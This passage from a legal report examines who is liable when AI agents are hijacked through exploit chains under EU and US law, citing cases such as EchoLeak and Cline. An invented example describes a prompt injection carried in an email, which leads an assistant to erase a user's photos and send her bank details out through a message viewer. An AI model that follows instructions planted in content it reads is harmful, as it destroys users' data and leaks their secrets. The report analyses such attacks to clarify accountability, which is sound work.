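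Reporting duties are already in force. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets these deadlines:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
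| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | Within one month |

According to TechTarget, a flaw is "actively exploited" when attackers have used it in a real attack, and severe incidents include introducing malicious code into a product. No attacker is known to have used EchoLeak or SearchLeak, so neither would have triggered a report. An unauthorised release like Cline's would probably trigger one if it happened today and the product was on the EU market. The duty wouldn't have made Cline answer its first warning any sooner, because in January 2026 a researcher had found the flaw but nobody was known to have exploited it.

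The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) notes that the deadline runs from when a manufacturer learns of the problem, even from a customer or a news report, and that the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. The Act can also help someone who sues for compensation, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

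### Negligence and economic loss in the United States

In the United States, a victim would often sue for negligence. The victim would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. Some victims could also sue under product liability law, but American courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product.

A supplier's most natural defence is that a criminal caused the loss. In an analysis of a recent bill, California Legislature staff explain that an independent force can break the connection between a careless act and the harm that follows. A deliberate crime often does so. But courts are less willing to accept this defence when the crime was foreseeable, and it generally fails when the risk of that crime was the reason to take care, as when a locksmith fits a faulty lock and a burglar gets in.

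For agents, the strength of this defence depends on a supplier's position in the chain. An integrator that connects a model to a mailbox knows that strangers can send email to that mailbox, so the integrator should prepare for hostile emails. The maker of an image viewer built before agents existed could more plausibly argue that it never expected the viewer to carry stolen data. That argument would weaken once someone had reported such an attack.

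The economic loss rule is a larger obstacle for many victims. American courts often reject negligence claims for financial harm that involves no injury or property damage. They want to prevent one mistake from creating unlimited claims, and they expect businesses to divide financial risks by contract. Stolen business plans and the cost of investigating a breach may fall under the rule, although states recognise different exceptions. European and American law therefore exclude claims for much of the same corporate data theft, for partly different reasons.

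A business is then left with its contract, and software contracts commonly disclaim warranties and cap damages. American courts usually enforce such terms between businesses, though many make exceptions for fraud or gross negligence. Consumers sometimes persuade a court that a term is too unfair to enforce. The deployer may also have no contract with the maker of the component that failed. A large customer can negotiate better terms with its integrator, but a small travel agency probably can't.

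### What California's AB 316 changes

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The University of San Diego (2025), in a letter supporting the bill, pointed out that an AI has no insurance or bank account, so a victim who could blame only the AI would get no compensation.

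The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) notes that defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. In a dispute over an exploit chain, the integrator could no longer argue in its defense that the model chose to obey a stranger's email, but it could still blame the stranger, another supplier or the victim. Because chains involve so many other parties to blame, AB 316 will probably matter less in these disputes than in accidents where an agent makes a mistake on its own.

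Baker Botts, a law firm, also asks how the law interacts with contractual limits on liability. A vendor might lose the argument that its AI acted autonomously but still owe very little because its contract caps its liability. The firm expects records of testing and human oversight to become more important, because companies will need them to show that they took reasonable care.

It is unclear whether any court has ruled on an agent exploit chain. Public accounts of the Cline attack don't mention a lawsuit, and companies often settle such disputes privately. Any prediction of how American courts would apply these rules to a chain therefore rests largely on older kinds of cases.

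### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

A regulator can act without waiting for a victim to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible harm to consumers. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that the agency had demanded documents from both companies about recent safety incidents. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds that, according to Curi's source, each demand ran to more than 50 pages and also covered safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The same source said the FTC planned to make top AI executives testify about their products.

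The request for marketing materials is relevant to agents because the FTC can act against deceptive claims. A company that advertises an agent for work in a customer's own accounts, but advises against that use on its safety page, could have to explain the difference. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A similar question about what users could reasonably avoid arose in the calendar dispute, where Anthropic relied on the user's choice of tools.

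An FTC investigation doesn't establish that anyone broke the law, and nothing public indicates that the agency is examining a particular exploit chain. Even a successful case might lead to new safeguards without compensating the people who lost something. But the FTC can compel a company to produce internal records, which could show when the company learned of a flaw and why it didn't fix it.

### One household and three suppliers

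In an invented case, Nora buys a household assistant in Germany in 2027. Its manufacturer has built in a file tool from a second company and a message viewer from a third. The file tool is supposed to stay inside one folder but doesn't check that it does, and the viewer loads pictures from any address.

A stranger emails Nora instructions for the assistant. When she asks it to tidy her inbox, it follows the stranger's instructions instead. It uses the file tool to erase her family photographs and sends her bank details out through the viewer. Nora pays €900 to recover the photographs, and a thief uses the bank details to take €3,000.

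The attack did two kinds of damage, and the law treats them very differently:

| Loss | Under the EU Directive | In a California negligence case |
|---|---|---|
| €900 to recover the photographs | She can probably claim all of it from the assistant's manufacturer or the file tool's maker | She must prove carelessness, and the court must decide whether erased files count as damaged property |
| €3,000 taken with her bank details | Excluded, because it follows from a leak | The economic loss rule may block it |

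Nora doesn't have to work out which company was more at fault for the loss of her photographs. The viewer's maker isn't liable for that loss, because the viewer played no part in it. If the assistant's manufacturer pays the €900, it can ask the file tool's maker for a contribution, and German law would settle the actual shares. Shapley shares would split the bill equally, because the erasure needed both the assistant's obedience and the tool's missing check. But the file tool's maker should probably pay more than half, because it promised a limit that it could easily have enforced, and nobody has a reliable way to stop a model from ever obeying hostile text.

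Slightly different facts would change the result. If volunteers had written the file tool outside any business, Nora could claim only from the assistant's manufacturer. If she had carelessly ignored an update that added the missing check, a court could reduce or refuse her compensation. If she had also used the photographs in her work as a photographer, she could claim nothing for them under the Directive.

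She would have to seek the €3,000 from her bank, under data protection law or under her contract with the assistant's manufacturer. The viewer's maker sent out the details that the thief used, but the Directive doesn't require it to pay for any of the harm.

If Nora lived in California, the assistant's manufacturer couldn't defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously. It would more likely argue that the stranger's crime was the real cause. Nora could make the strong reply that an assistant that reads email should be built to handle hostile email. She might have more trouble with the terms she accepted when she installed the assistant, since they could cap her damages or send the dispute to private arbitration. A lawsuit against three companies might also cost more than the €3,900 she lost.
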